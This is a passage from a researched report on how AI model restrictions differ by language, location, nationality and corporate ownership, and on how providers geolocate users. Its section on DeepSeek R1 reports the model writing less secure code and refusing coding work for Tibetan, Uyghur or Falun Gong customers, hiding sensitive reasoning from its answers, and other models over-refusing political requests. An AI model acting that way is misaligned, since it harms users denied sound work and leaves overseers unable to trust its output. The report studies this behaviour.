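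The downloaded model's restrictions therefore vary, unintentionally, with the user's language rather than their location. The model behaves the same for a Korean speaker in Seoul as for one in north-east China, where Korean is a minority language. None of these studies tested Tibetan or Uyghur, so they don't show whether R1's restrictions are weaker in those languages, even though many of the censored topics concern their speakers.

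A model that refuses less often is not always more helpful. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers sidestepped the request without refusing it, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would miss most of this evasion. Language also affects refusals by models from outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked about political figures, found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and that the French company Mistral's model refused most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals may have been honest, because the study counted answers in which the model said it did not know the person as refusals.

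### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

Trained restrictions may also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this with R1's raw weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's app or API could interfere. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase about the customer to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another model then graded the code for security flaws.

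When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities, against 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. The site it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

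The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each combination produced only 250 programs, and among 121 combinations chance alone could lift one or two that far above the baseline. The significant results for several related groups are better evidence, though CrowdStrike does not give their rates. The grading model was also imperfect, agreeing with a human on 91% of 85 samples.

The refusals are easier to interpret. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in R1's answers to political questions, where sensitive terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

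CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It tentatively attributes the bad code to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

### Training the restrictions out

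Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and try to remove the restrictions its developer put in. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this in February 2025. It identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages, and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In the notes published with the model, titled *R1 1776*, Perplexity says that it checked for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples and that the model kept its reasoning ability.

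After the retraining, Naseh and colleagues found no refusals or stock statements in R1 1776's answers to their 10,030 prompts, but its accuracy was more doubtful. For 600 of the prompts, they compared its answers with those they had managed to get from the original R1, and asked two OpenAI models which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. One R1 1776 answer wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, which he signed but did not help write.

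These percentages show only which answer the judges preferred, so both answers in a pair could be good, or both bad. The researchers were also testing their own method against Perplexity's. Still, the Qin Yongmin answer shows that a model can come to discuss a subject more freely without knowing any more about it.

### Whose taboos the tests measure

These evaluations can also reflect the researchers' own view of what counts as political censorship. Pan and Xu took their questions from events censored in China, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages blocked by the Chinese government. Naseh and colleagues used an archive of deleted Chinese articles and treated an OpenAI model as a roughly neutral reference on China. Questions about China's taboos will naturally draw most refusals from Chinese models, and a Chinese researcher could draw up a list on which American models looked evasive.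 Such lists can easily be misleading. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many were harmful requests that any cautious model would turn down.

American models also treat China as a special case. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found a similar pattern for a wider group of countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It sent requests from Australia to ten models, most of them American. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five permissive countries, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are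 stifling political speech*. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models often cited local law, even though those laws did not apply in Australia. Some models, including Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none of the requests to write political flyers, so developers can avoid this kind of over-blocking.

The objection is strongest against broad rankings of Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones and found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. The objection is weaker against experiments that change only a city name and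 compare a model with itself. Some errors also don't depend on national perspective, such as calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese nuclear scientist. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tried to reduce the problem by testing models on both American and Chinese issues in both languages.

### How to measure a difference between places

Most of these studies compare models, languages or subjects. To find out whether a service treats two countries differently, a researcher has to send the same prompts repeatedly from verified locations in both, using the same account type, language, model version and date. The date matters because companies change filters without notice. Account type is harder to hold fixed because some Chinese services accept only mainland phone numbers, which are linked to identity cards. If the weights are public, the researcher should also test the downloaded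 model outside the service. A refusal that appears in both countries and in the downloaded model probably comes from training, while one that appears in only one country comes from something the provider added.

The number of prompts depends on the size of the difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the refusal rates in the two places. The usual thresholds are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real one. They correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of independent prompts needed in each place is

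n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For refusal rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196 prompts per place. Distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. The prompts have to be independent, because asking one question 196 times would measure only how the service treats that question, though repeats can still show whether a refusal is stable. Researchers usually need fewer prompts if they send identical ones from both places, since they can then compare the responses to each prompt directly.

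A researcher can use a VPN to run such a test cheaply from one desk, but the results can be misleading. Many people share a VPN's addresses, and a service that recognises them may respond with extra checks or a block, which the researcher could mistake for a national rule. The service may also ignore the address and go by the account country, so the researcher would find no difference even though local users face one. Using a computer and an account located in the country avoids both errors.

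## How a provider works out where a user is

A provider has to infer a user's country from indirect evidence. An IP address or GPS reading is evidence of where a device is now, while a phone number, bank card or passport is evidence of where its owner once signed up, opened an account or became a citizen. These can point to different countries without any of them being wrong. For example, someone who moved from Manila to Rome last year may have an Italian IP address but a Philippine bank card and passport.

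### IP address databases

Most providers start with the IP address, because the user doesn't have to do anything. They look it up in a commercial database that gives one location to each range of addresses. Database companies start with the records of the five regional internet registries, which include the country each address holder declared. They add routing data, customer corrections, and "geofeeds", files in which network operators state where they use their addresses. Often nobody checks these statements.

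The database company IPinfo also measures how long each address takes to reply to the company's machines in more than 1,200 places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip means the address is at most about 100 kilometres from the machine.

Databases that rely on declarations give the wrong location when a company registers a block of IP addresses in one part of the world and uses it in another. *WHEREIS* (2026) measured how often three databases detected this. IPinfo detected 65% to 92% of such blocks, depending on the registry, and MaxMind detected 19% to 47%. DB-IP detected only 7% of those from Africa's registry.

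*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four databases that match internet addresses to locations against the known positions of schools and volunteers' measuring devices, using 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. Their estimates of position within a country were much less accurate, especially for mobile connections. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile ones. In Africa, 66% to 72% of all estimates were more than 100 kilometres out, compared with 9% to 20% in Europe.

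Mobile operators cause much of this error by spreading one range of addresses over a wide area. About 70% of the mobile ranges covered places more than 100 kilometres apart, so a database that gives each range a single location will be wrong for most of those places. Changing databases doesn't solve this, since all four did about equally badly on mobile networks. MaxMind publishes an accuracy radius with each estimate, which a provider might use to spot doubtful ones, but the true position lay outside that radius in 51% of observations.

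The figure of under 1% for wrong countries probably understates how often the databases make this error. Nabi and colleagues studied schools, which stay in one place, and removed addresses that appeared in more than one location to exclude VPNs and shared connections, so they measured the users who are easiest to locate. Even among these users, the country errors came in clusters. MaxMind and IP2Location both placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, about one in seven of all the satellite connections in the sample. Satellite traffic joins the wider internet at a ground station, which can be in another country, so an entire island's users may get the wrong rules at once.

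### Roaming phones and travel eSIMs

A phone used abroad connects to a local mast, but the local network usually sends its internet traffic back to the home operator, which assigns the IP address. This arrangement, called home-routed roaming, makes a Japanese tourist in Paris appear to be in Japan. The alternative, local breakout, sends the traffic straight from the visited network to the internet but requires closer agreements between operators.

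A travel eSIM, a SIM profile that people download instead of buying a plastic card, can make a user appear to be in a third country. In *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025) bought 25 eSIM plans, used them all from one place in the United States and looked up their IP addresses. Ten of the addresses were abroad: two in China, two in Poland, and one each in Singapore, Denmark, Norway, Germany, England and the Isle of Man. Holafly, an Irish company, gave them an address belonging to China Mobile. With an eSIM, they could also watch ViuTV, a streaming service normally unavailable in the United States, without a VPN. Geolocation databases disagreed about one British company's address, which IPinfo and DB-IP placed in the United States and MaxMind in the United Kingdom.

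The researchers tested from a single location, so the share of ten in 25 may not hold elsewhere. *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem* (2024), which examined one large eSIM seller, found no roaming plan that used local breakout. The operator behind the seller's plan for Turkey was Polish, but the plan sent traffic out through Amsterdam, so a tourist using it in Istanbul would have appeared to be in the Netherlands.

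These routes can cut people off from AI models. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several AI companies, uses the IP address to decide a user's region. In *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user in Japan had lost access to models that are available there. The reply said one possible cause was that the traffic was passing through a restricted country such as China, in which case Cursor would block the models even for someone in Japan. An American using Holafly's plan in Chicago could be blocked in the same way.

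### VPN servers that are somewhere else

For a VPN user, an IP database can at best locate the VPN's server, which may not be where the VPN company says it is. Zachary Weinberg and colleagues documented such mismatches in 2018. One service they examined advertised servers in almost every country, including North Korea, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Weinberg thought companies probably misstated locations because many servers in one place are cheaper than one server in each of many places.

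*Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, by Dowling, Martins and Donnini, gives newer figures. IPinfo published the test in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The researchers connected to the advertised locations of 20 VPN services, recorded about 150,000 exit addresses and timed the replies. Seventeen of the services sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they named. In 38 countries, the test found no measurable exit for any service that claimed a server there. All five services that offered the Bahamas used machines in the United States. Other IP location databases placed about 8,000 of the exit addresses in the wrong country, usually because they had accepted the VPN company's own declaration.

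IPinfo sells location data, so it has an interest in showing that its competitors are wrong. But outsiders can check the reply times. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), an academic study of VPN measurements, also found 48 of 221 exits outside the country the VPN claimed. That study is only partly independent, because it used IPinfo's data for part of the check.

The choice of database can therefore determine whether a VPN user escapes a rule. NordVPN's "Somalia" server is in Nice. If a user in Lyon connects through it, a provider whose database uses the declared location will apply Somalia's rules, while one whose database is based on measured reply times will apply France's. The second provider is right only by luck, because it has located the server, not the user, and would also apply France's rules to someone connecting from Toronto.

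### Bluesky's block of Mississippi

Location errors of 200 kilometres matter much more for a rule that covers one American state than for a rule that covers a large country. On 22 August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi after the Supreme Court let the state enforce a law requiring age checks for every user. The company said in *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) that it would block all "Mississippi IP addresses" while the courts considered the law, because its small team could not build the required systems and it risked fines of up to $10,000 per user.

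The block also affected people outside Mississippi. The Independent reported that some lost access, apparently because mobile companies routed their traffic through the state, and that Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, promised an update to its location detection. Fixed connections had trouble too. In *Problems accessing Bluesky social media in Shreveport with Comcast* (2025), a post on the internet provider Comcast's support forum, a church volunteer in Louisiana wrote that the church's internet address appeared to be in Bentonia, Mississippi, about 300 kilometres away. Comcast replied that other companies compile the location data and that the church should ask them for a correction. In the meantime, it recommended a VPN, the same tool used by people evading Mississippi's law.

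The block also missed some people inside the state. One resident, Nic Nichols, told the Mississippi Free Press that Bluesky still worked when she used mobile data instead of Wi-Fi. Four of the six Mississippi users interviewed for the paper had turned to VPNs, though six people are too few to estimate a rate. On 8 December, Bluesky reopened to Mississippi adults who proved their age with an identity document, a payment card or part of their social security number. Its app now also has a prompt that lets users correct a wrong location by sharing their GPS position, which Bluesky promises will not leave the device.

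### GPS and the phone network

A phone works out its position from GPS satellites, mobile masts, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth signals, as the US National Security Agency explains in *Limiting Location Data Exposure* (2026). Outdoors, the result is usually accurate to within metres, far more precise than is necessary to apply a national rule. But an app or website must ask the user's permission to read this position, many desktop computers have no GPS receiver, and people can install software that reports a false position. The NSA warns that location data can reveal daily routines and unknown associations between people and places. Bluesky's prompt reduces this risk because the device can convert the coordinates into a country or state without sharing the coordinates themselves.

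Mobile operators have separate evidence of a user's location because they know which mast a phone is using. With home-routed roaming, the IP address points to the home country, but the home operator still learns which network the customer is visiting. An AI company would have to get this information from the operator or one of its partners.

Some of those partners are easy to join. Motallebighomi and colleagues signed up as eSIM resellers with two platforms, using only an email address and a means of payment. One of them, Telnyx, showed them the approximate location of each active customer, in some cases accurate to within half a mile, although it did not update in real time as the phone moved between cities. A company that only wants to know whether someone is in France would expose far more about its users than the rule requires if it bought that kind of data.

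### Records and device settings

The other common signals come from accounts and settings. The table shows what each is worth as evidence.

| Signal | How the provider gets it | What it really indicates | How it misleads | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Sends a code by text message at sign-up | The country that issued the number | Emigrants often keep their old number | Can identify the person where SIM cards are registered to a name |
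| Payment card | Reads the billing details | The country of the bank | Free users have none, and foreigners may hold local cards | Name and billing address |
| App-store country | Receives it from the store | Where the user registered the store account | The record can outlast a move | Low, since it is only a country |
| Identity document | Asks for a photograph or scan | Citizenship, or permission to live somewhere | The holder may be anywhere | The highest: name, face and date of birth |
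| Time zone | Reads the browser's setting | How the user set the clock | Neighbouring countries share one, and users can change it | Low, though it helps sites recognise a device |
| Interface language | Receives it with each request | What the user likes to read | French is as usual in Montreal and Geneva as in Paris | Low, with the same risk of recognition |

Companies rarely publish error rates for these signals, so outsiders can't compare them with IP databases. Companies do sometimes check one record against another. Anthropic tells customers whose card it has declined to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported location. This makes it harder to use a borrowed card with an invented address, but it doesn't show where the customer is. Apple goes further and normally requires a payment method from the new country before a user can change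 the country of a store account.

Time zone and language are too weak to locate a user on their own, and are more useful for revealing conflicts with other signals. If a browser is set to Tokyo time but the IP address is in Texas, the user may be on a VPN, or may be a visitor from Japan who has not changed their laptop's clock.

### What users write

People mention landlords, bus lines and local prices in conversation, and a language model can often infer where they are from these details. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of having GPT-4o infer eight personal attributes, including current location, from a person's posts. On invented profiles, the methods succeeded 87% to 89% of the time across all eight attributes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. A guess could count as correct if it named the right wider region but missed the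 town, though the wider region may be all that a national rule needs. The researchers tested only age and sex on real Reddit comments, so their study gives no real-world figure for location.

A model can interpret a text correctly and still get its author's location wrong. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to identify countries from the locations that X users had typed in their profiles. In a sample of 500 users, the model interpreted the typed text correctly 96.4% of the time. When the researchers examined the full profiles of 392 users to find their true country, the model's answer was correct for only 82.65% of them. Many people also write too little to be located. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on the social network Truth Social, could assign only 33.58% of 190,445 users to an American state.

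Chatbot conversations are also unreliable evidence of a user's location because people ask about places they are not in. A provider that assumed users were in the places they asked about would apply the wrong country's rules to someone planning a holiday abroad.

Users also have trouble withholding this signal. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the evidence behind a typical correct guess came from only about 3% of a person's posts, and the person would have had trouble identifying those posts. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that deleting names of people and cities with software does little to hide indirect clues such as a distinctive landmark. Photographs can also reveal a location. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks, reports that in April 2025 people uploaded pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place. Both provider and user may prefer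 that the provider ask for the user's country rather than infer it, even though the user can lie.

### From signals to a decision

The simplest way to combine signals is to rank them and use the best one available. The Truth Social study did this with confidence scores: 1.0 for a location in the account's own details, 0.9 for one in the username, 0.6 for telling phrases, 0.2 for the frequency of certain words and 0.1 for the locations of friends. A stricter method is to refuse service if any signal points to an unsupported place. Google's AI services appear to work somewhat like this. In *"Not currently available in your location" error*, on Google's developer forum, kan_miian complained of losing access despite a paid subscription. The reply gave two common causes. Google may block data-centre IP addresses, which proxies use, or the account may have an unsupported country on record.

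Under a strict method, one outdated signal can lock out a legitimate user. OpenAI acknowledges that people in supported countries sometimes get an error meant for unsupported ones, for example after using the internet in an unsupported country and returning home. It advises them to clear their browser cookies, which suggests that data stored during the trip can outweigh their current IP address.

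A third method weighs each signal by how often it is right. If R is the country with the rule, then

new odds of being in R = old odds × (share of people in R who show the signal ÷ share of people elsewhere who show it)

The provider repeats the multiplication for each signal. This works only if the signals' errors are independent, and several signals tend to be wrong together. A Brazilian engineer who has settled in Lisbon may have a Brazilian phone number, payment card and app-store account. All three point to Brazil because they date from before the move, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

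### A worked example

In this invented example, a service has 1,000,000 users in country R and 4,000,000 elsewhere, and it uses IP addresses to apply a rule that covers everyone physically in R. Of the users in R, 5% use a VPN that exits abroad, so the service fails to apply the rule to 50,000 people. The IP database also mistakenly locates 0.5% of the 4,000,000 other users in R, so the service wrongly applies the rule to 20,000 people. That 0.5% is pessimistic for most countries, because Nabi and colleagues' figure of under 1% counts users placed in any wrong country.

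The address alone is strong evidence here. It multiplies the odds that a user is in R by 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190, from 1:4 to 47.5:1. Of the 970,000 users the service blocks, 98% are really in R.

The provider then decides to stop the 50,000 as well. Suppose that 10% of users elsewhere also use VPNs, for work or privacy, and that a detector recognises 90% of VPN sessions. Blocking those sessions stops 45,000 evaders and 360,000 other people, eight for every one. As IPinfo notes, security systems assess the VPN's server and not the user behind it, so the detector can't separate the two groups. A better detector would not improve the proportion either:

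people wrongly blocked per evader stopped = (VPN share elsewhere × users elsewhere) ÷ (VPN share in R × users in R) = (0.10 × 4,000,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000,000) = 8

The detector's success rate is the same for both groups, so it cancels out. With these populations, the two groups would be equal only if 40% of users in R were on VPNs.

The provider could use the account country instead, refusing anyone whose account is registered in R even if the address is foreign. Suppose 90% of the evaders have such accounts, as do 1% of users elsewhere, mostly people who have moved away from R or are travelling. The table compares the three policies and leaves out the small number of people whom two checks would catch.

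| Policy | Escapes | Over-blocked |
|---|---|---|
| IP address only | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| IP address, and block detected VPNs | 5,000 | 380,000 |
| IP address, and block accounts registered in R | 5,000 | 60,000 |

Whether either extra check is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking VPNs reduces total harm only if one escape is more than eight times as bad as one wrongful refusal. That may be true of a tool that undresses people in photographs, and the service can block VPN users from that feature alone. It seems unlikely for a whole chatbot that people use for homework and recipes.

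The provider can reduce the damage by asking for more evidence when it detects a VPN. In the example, it would ask 405,000 people to confirm their country, perhaps with a GPS reading that stays on the device. The other users would send only their IP address, as they already do. Some people would refuse or have no GPS receiver, and some evaders would fake the reading, so the provider would still have to decide how to treat them.

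The account check looks much better than the VPN check in the table only because of whom it blocks. The 40,000 additional people it blocks outside R are mostly emigrants and travellers, and blocking them counts as a mistake because the rule covers people who are physically in R. If R's law claimed to cover its citizens wherever they live, many of these people would be among those it was meant to cover.

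## Travellers, citizens and owners: which link to a country counts

Even a provider that knew where every user was would have to decide which country's rules apply to them. The Brazilian engineer in Lisbon, for example, is resident in one country and a citizen of another. A connecting factor is the link that ties a person to a country's rules, and providers and governments use five: presence, residence, account country, nationality and the ownership of the company someone works for. For most people, all five links are to the same country, so the choice makes no difference. The choice matters when someone travels, emigrates or works for a foreign-owned firm.

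### Presence

Anthropic decides who may use Claude mainly by where they are. In 2025 its help pages limited Claude.ai to customers "physically located" in a supported region, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the list of supported regions part of the contract. A subscriber from Paris who flies to Moscow for two weeks may not use Claude there, and she gets no refund unless the law requires one.

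OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere, so a traveller could lose the account as well as access during the trip. Google lets developers use its Gemini models through the API, and offer apps built on them, only in regions on its list.

Presence can also benefit a visitor. Google may use what developers send to the free version of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not if the developer is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. An American developer visiting Rome has this protection only until they return home.

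The contract and the location check can give different results for a traveller. If the Parisian's phone uses home-routed roaming in Moscow, Anthropic's servers receive a French IP address and give her access. She is then breaking the terms, perhaps without knowing it.

### Residence and the EU's portability rule

Physical presence is a poor test for subscriptions. Studios and sports leagues sell rights country by country, so a French subscriber to a streaming service could once lose access, or find a different catalogue, on a weekend in Brussels. Since April 2018, Regulation (EU) 2017/1128 has required paid online content services to give subscribers who are temporarily in another EU country the same content, on the same range of devices, at no extra charge. The law treats the viewing as if it took place in the subscriber's country of residence, so a service with French rights doesn't need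 Belgian ones.

The provider then has to establish where the subscriber lives, using no more than two of the eleven kinds of evidence the regulation lists. Eight are fairly strong, such as an identity document, payment details, a utility bill or a phone contract. The other three are a billing or postal address, the subscriber's own declaration and an IP address check, and a provider may normally use one of these only alongside one of the stronger kinds. The provider checks when the contract begins and when it is renewed. In between, it may check again only if it has reasonable doubts. An IP check alone is then enough, but the provider must record the result as a yes or no, without keeping the location.

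The regulation defines a temporary stay only as one for "a limited period of time", so the service has to guess whether a student from Lyon on a year's exchange in Madrid qualifies. The right also applies only within the EU. British subscribers lost it at the end of 2020, when the UK left the single market.

A chatbot subscription probably falls outside the regulation, which covers broadcasts and services that mainly provide copyright works. An AI company could still copy the idea and apply subscribers' home-country rules when they take short trips abroad. But the regulation works because every EU country agreed to treat visitors as if they were watching at home. Russia has not agreed to do the same for visiting French users of Claude, nor has Illinois for visitors who want AI therapy.

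Residence already determines some contract terms for chatbots. OpenAI has separate terms for people who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Anthropic lets residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan cancel a new subscription within seven days without giving a reason. A Seoul resident keeps that right during a trip to London, although access to Claude depends on the user's physical location.

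### Account country, and Apple's mixed rule

Google assigns every account a country, which determines which Google company provides the service and which version of the terms applies. For an account more than a year old, Google uses the country where the person has usually used its services over the past year. Frequent travel therefore makes little difference, but Google warns that the country can take about a year to update after a move. A family that moves from Brazil to Portugal may spend its first year there under Google's terms for Brazil.

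Apple has used both account country and physical location to decide who can use a feature. In March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, made Apple allow iPhone users to install apps from marketplaces other than its own. Apple offered this only to users whose account was set to an EU country and whose phone was in the EU. People who left could keep using the apps they had installed from these marketplaces, but could update them for only 30 days. A student from Milan who spent a semester in Boston would then stop getting security fixes for those apps.

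Apple used almost the same definition of a European phone when it launched Apple Intelligence in October 2024. It withheld the AI features only from iPhones that were in the EU and had an account registered there, and it lifted the restriction the following spring. An American tourist in Rome could therefore use Apple Intelligence but could not install an app marketplace other than Apple's. An Italian in New York could use Apple Intelligence and, for the first month there, could still update apps from such a marketplace.

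Requiring both links keeps out people who have only one, such as tourists and anyone who changes an account setting to get a feature. It also excludes eligible people when either check is wrong. If the location check wrongly excluded 3% of eligible people and the account record a different 3%, the rule would exclude 6%. Apple opposed the Digital Markets Act, so it had little reason to mind a definition that left some people out.

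### Ownership

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get access to Claude by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic ended this in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban included any "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that the companies would train their own models on Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, no major American AI company had made such a rule before.

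The announcement does not explain how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Lyon. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, so it controls the firm in Lyon. The US Treasury follows control up the chain this way when it applies sanctions, and Anthropic's emphasis on control suggests it would do the same.

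Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers Volvo Cars, which is based in Gothenburg but has a Chinese majority owner, Geely. It would not cover a company in which several Chinese investors each hold a small stake, unless Anthropic could show that they act together. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Barred companies may try to buy access through a reseller. From 20 November 2026, outside services need OpenAI's approval to offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

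In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's May and November lists of supported regions and found them identical. A new usage policy, which Anthropic had announced on 8 October, did take effect on 12 November, but it mostly clarified existing rules.

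By Meduza's account, Anthropic's regional rules exclude three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in such a region, and their employees even when they are in a supported one
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

The last of these is broader than the 2025 example, which mentioned only corporate owners. The difference could matter a lot to a Russian who emigrated to Berlin and founded a start-up there. The start-up may use Claude if "from" refers to where the owner lives, but not if it refers to nationality.

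### Nationality and the order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In effect, it was a ban until Anthropic had a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried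 by News Times.

Nationality has long been part of American export law. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a visiting German engineer, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Germany, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and so has much less to carry home than the engineer.

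The letter also covered far more people than the ones officials were worried about. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The order applied equally to a nurse in Canada, yet a check on the account holder's nationality would not have stopped a Russian agent who borrowed an American's account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

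Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, Americans included. It gave no reason beyond ensuring compliance, but it would have struggled to exclude only foreign nationals. It had begun identity checks only in April and did not require them of everyone, so it can't have known most users' nationality. Restricting the models to American IP addresses would have let in millions of foreign nationals who live in the United States. Checking nationality properly would have meant collecting passports from what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people", and from the staff and customers of every business that had built a product on the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to establish users' nationality.

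Reports of the letter use both "foreign national" and "foreign person". In ordinary speech a green-card holder is a foreign national, but export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons. A company sorting users that evening would also have had to know which meaning applied.

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go without a licence to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick credits Anthropic with committing to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. This version was much easier to apply because Anthropic only had to check whether a person worked for a listed organisation, instead of finding out each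 person's citizenship.

On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Because they ended completely, no one learned whether a provider could have applied a nationality rule to the general public.

Some users believe that Anthropic has since begun to exclude people by nationality. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported in October 2026 that they had lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the regional rules that Meduza describes do not list it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude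 Access* (2026) reported mixed experiences among holders of Chinese passports, some of whom kept their accounts after the check. That is evidence against a blanket rule, at least for Chinese citizens. Connecting from an unsupported country can also trigger a check, so some of these users may have lost their accounts because of an earlier trip home.

### One engineer, three countries

Suppose a Chinese citizen lives in Paris, works there for the French subsidiary of a Chinese company, and spends a week in Texas. She opened her Apple account in Shanghai and never changed its country.

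| Connecting factor | Country | A rule that uses it | What it does to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | United States | Anthropic's list of supported regions | She may use Claude, as she may in Paris |
| Residence | France | OpenAI's terms for European residents | She keeps her European contract while in Texas |
| Account country | China | Apple's store for mainland China | She can't download ChatGPT, though its website works |
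| Nationality | China | The Commerce Department's order, while it lasted | No Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in Paris or Texas |
| Ownership | China | Anthropic's ownership rule | Her employer can't have an account, so she has no Claude at work |

It is less clear whether she can use her private Claude subscription. According to Meduza's summary, the rule on employees covers staff of companies registered in an unsupported region, and her employer is registered in France. She may therefore be free to use Claude privately in the evening, on the same laptop where she can't use it for work. A colleague employed directly by the parent company in China and posted to the same office couldn't use it for either purpose.

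### Matching the link to the purpose

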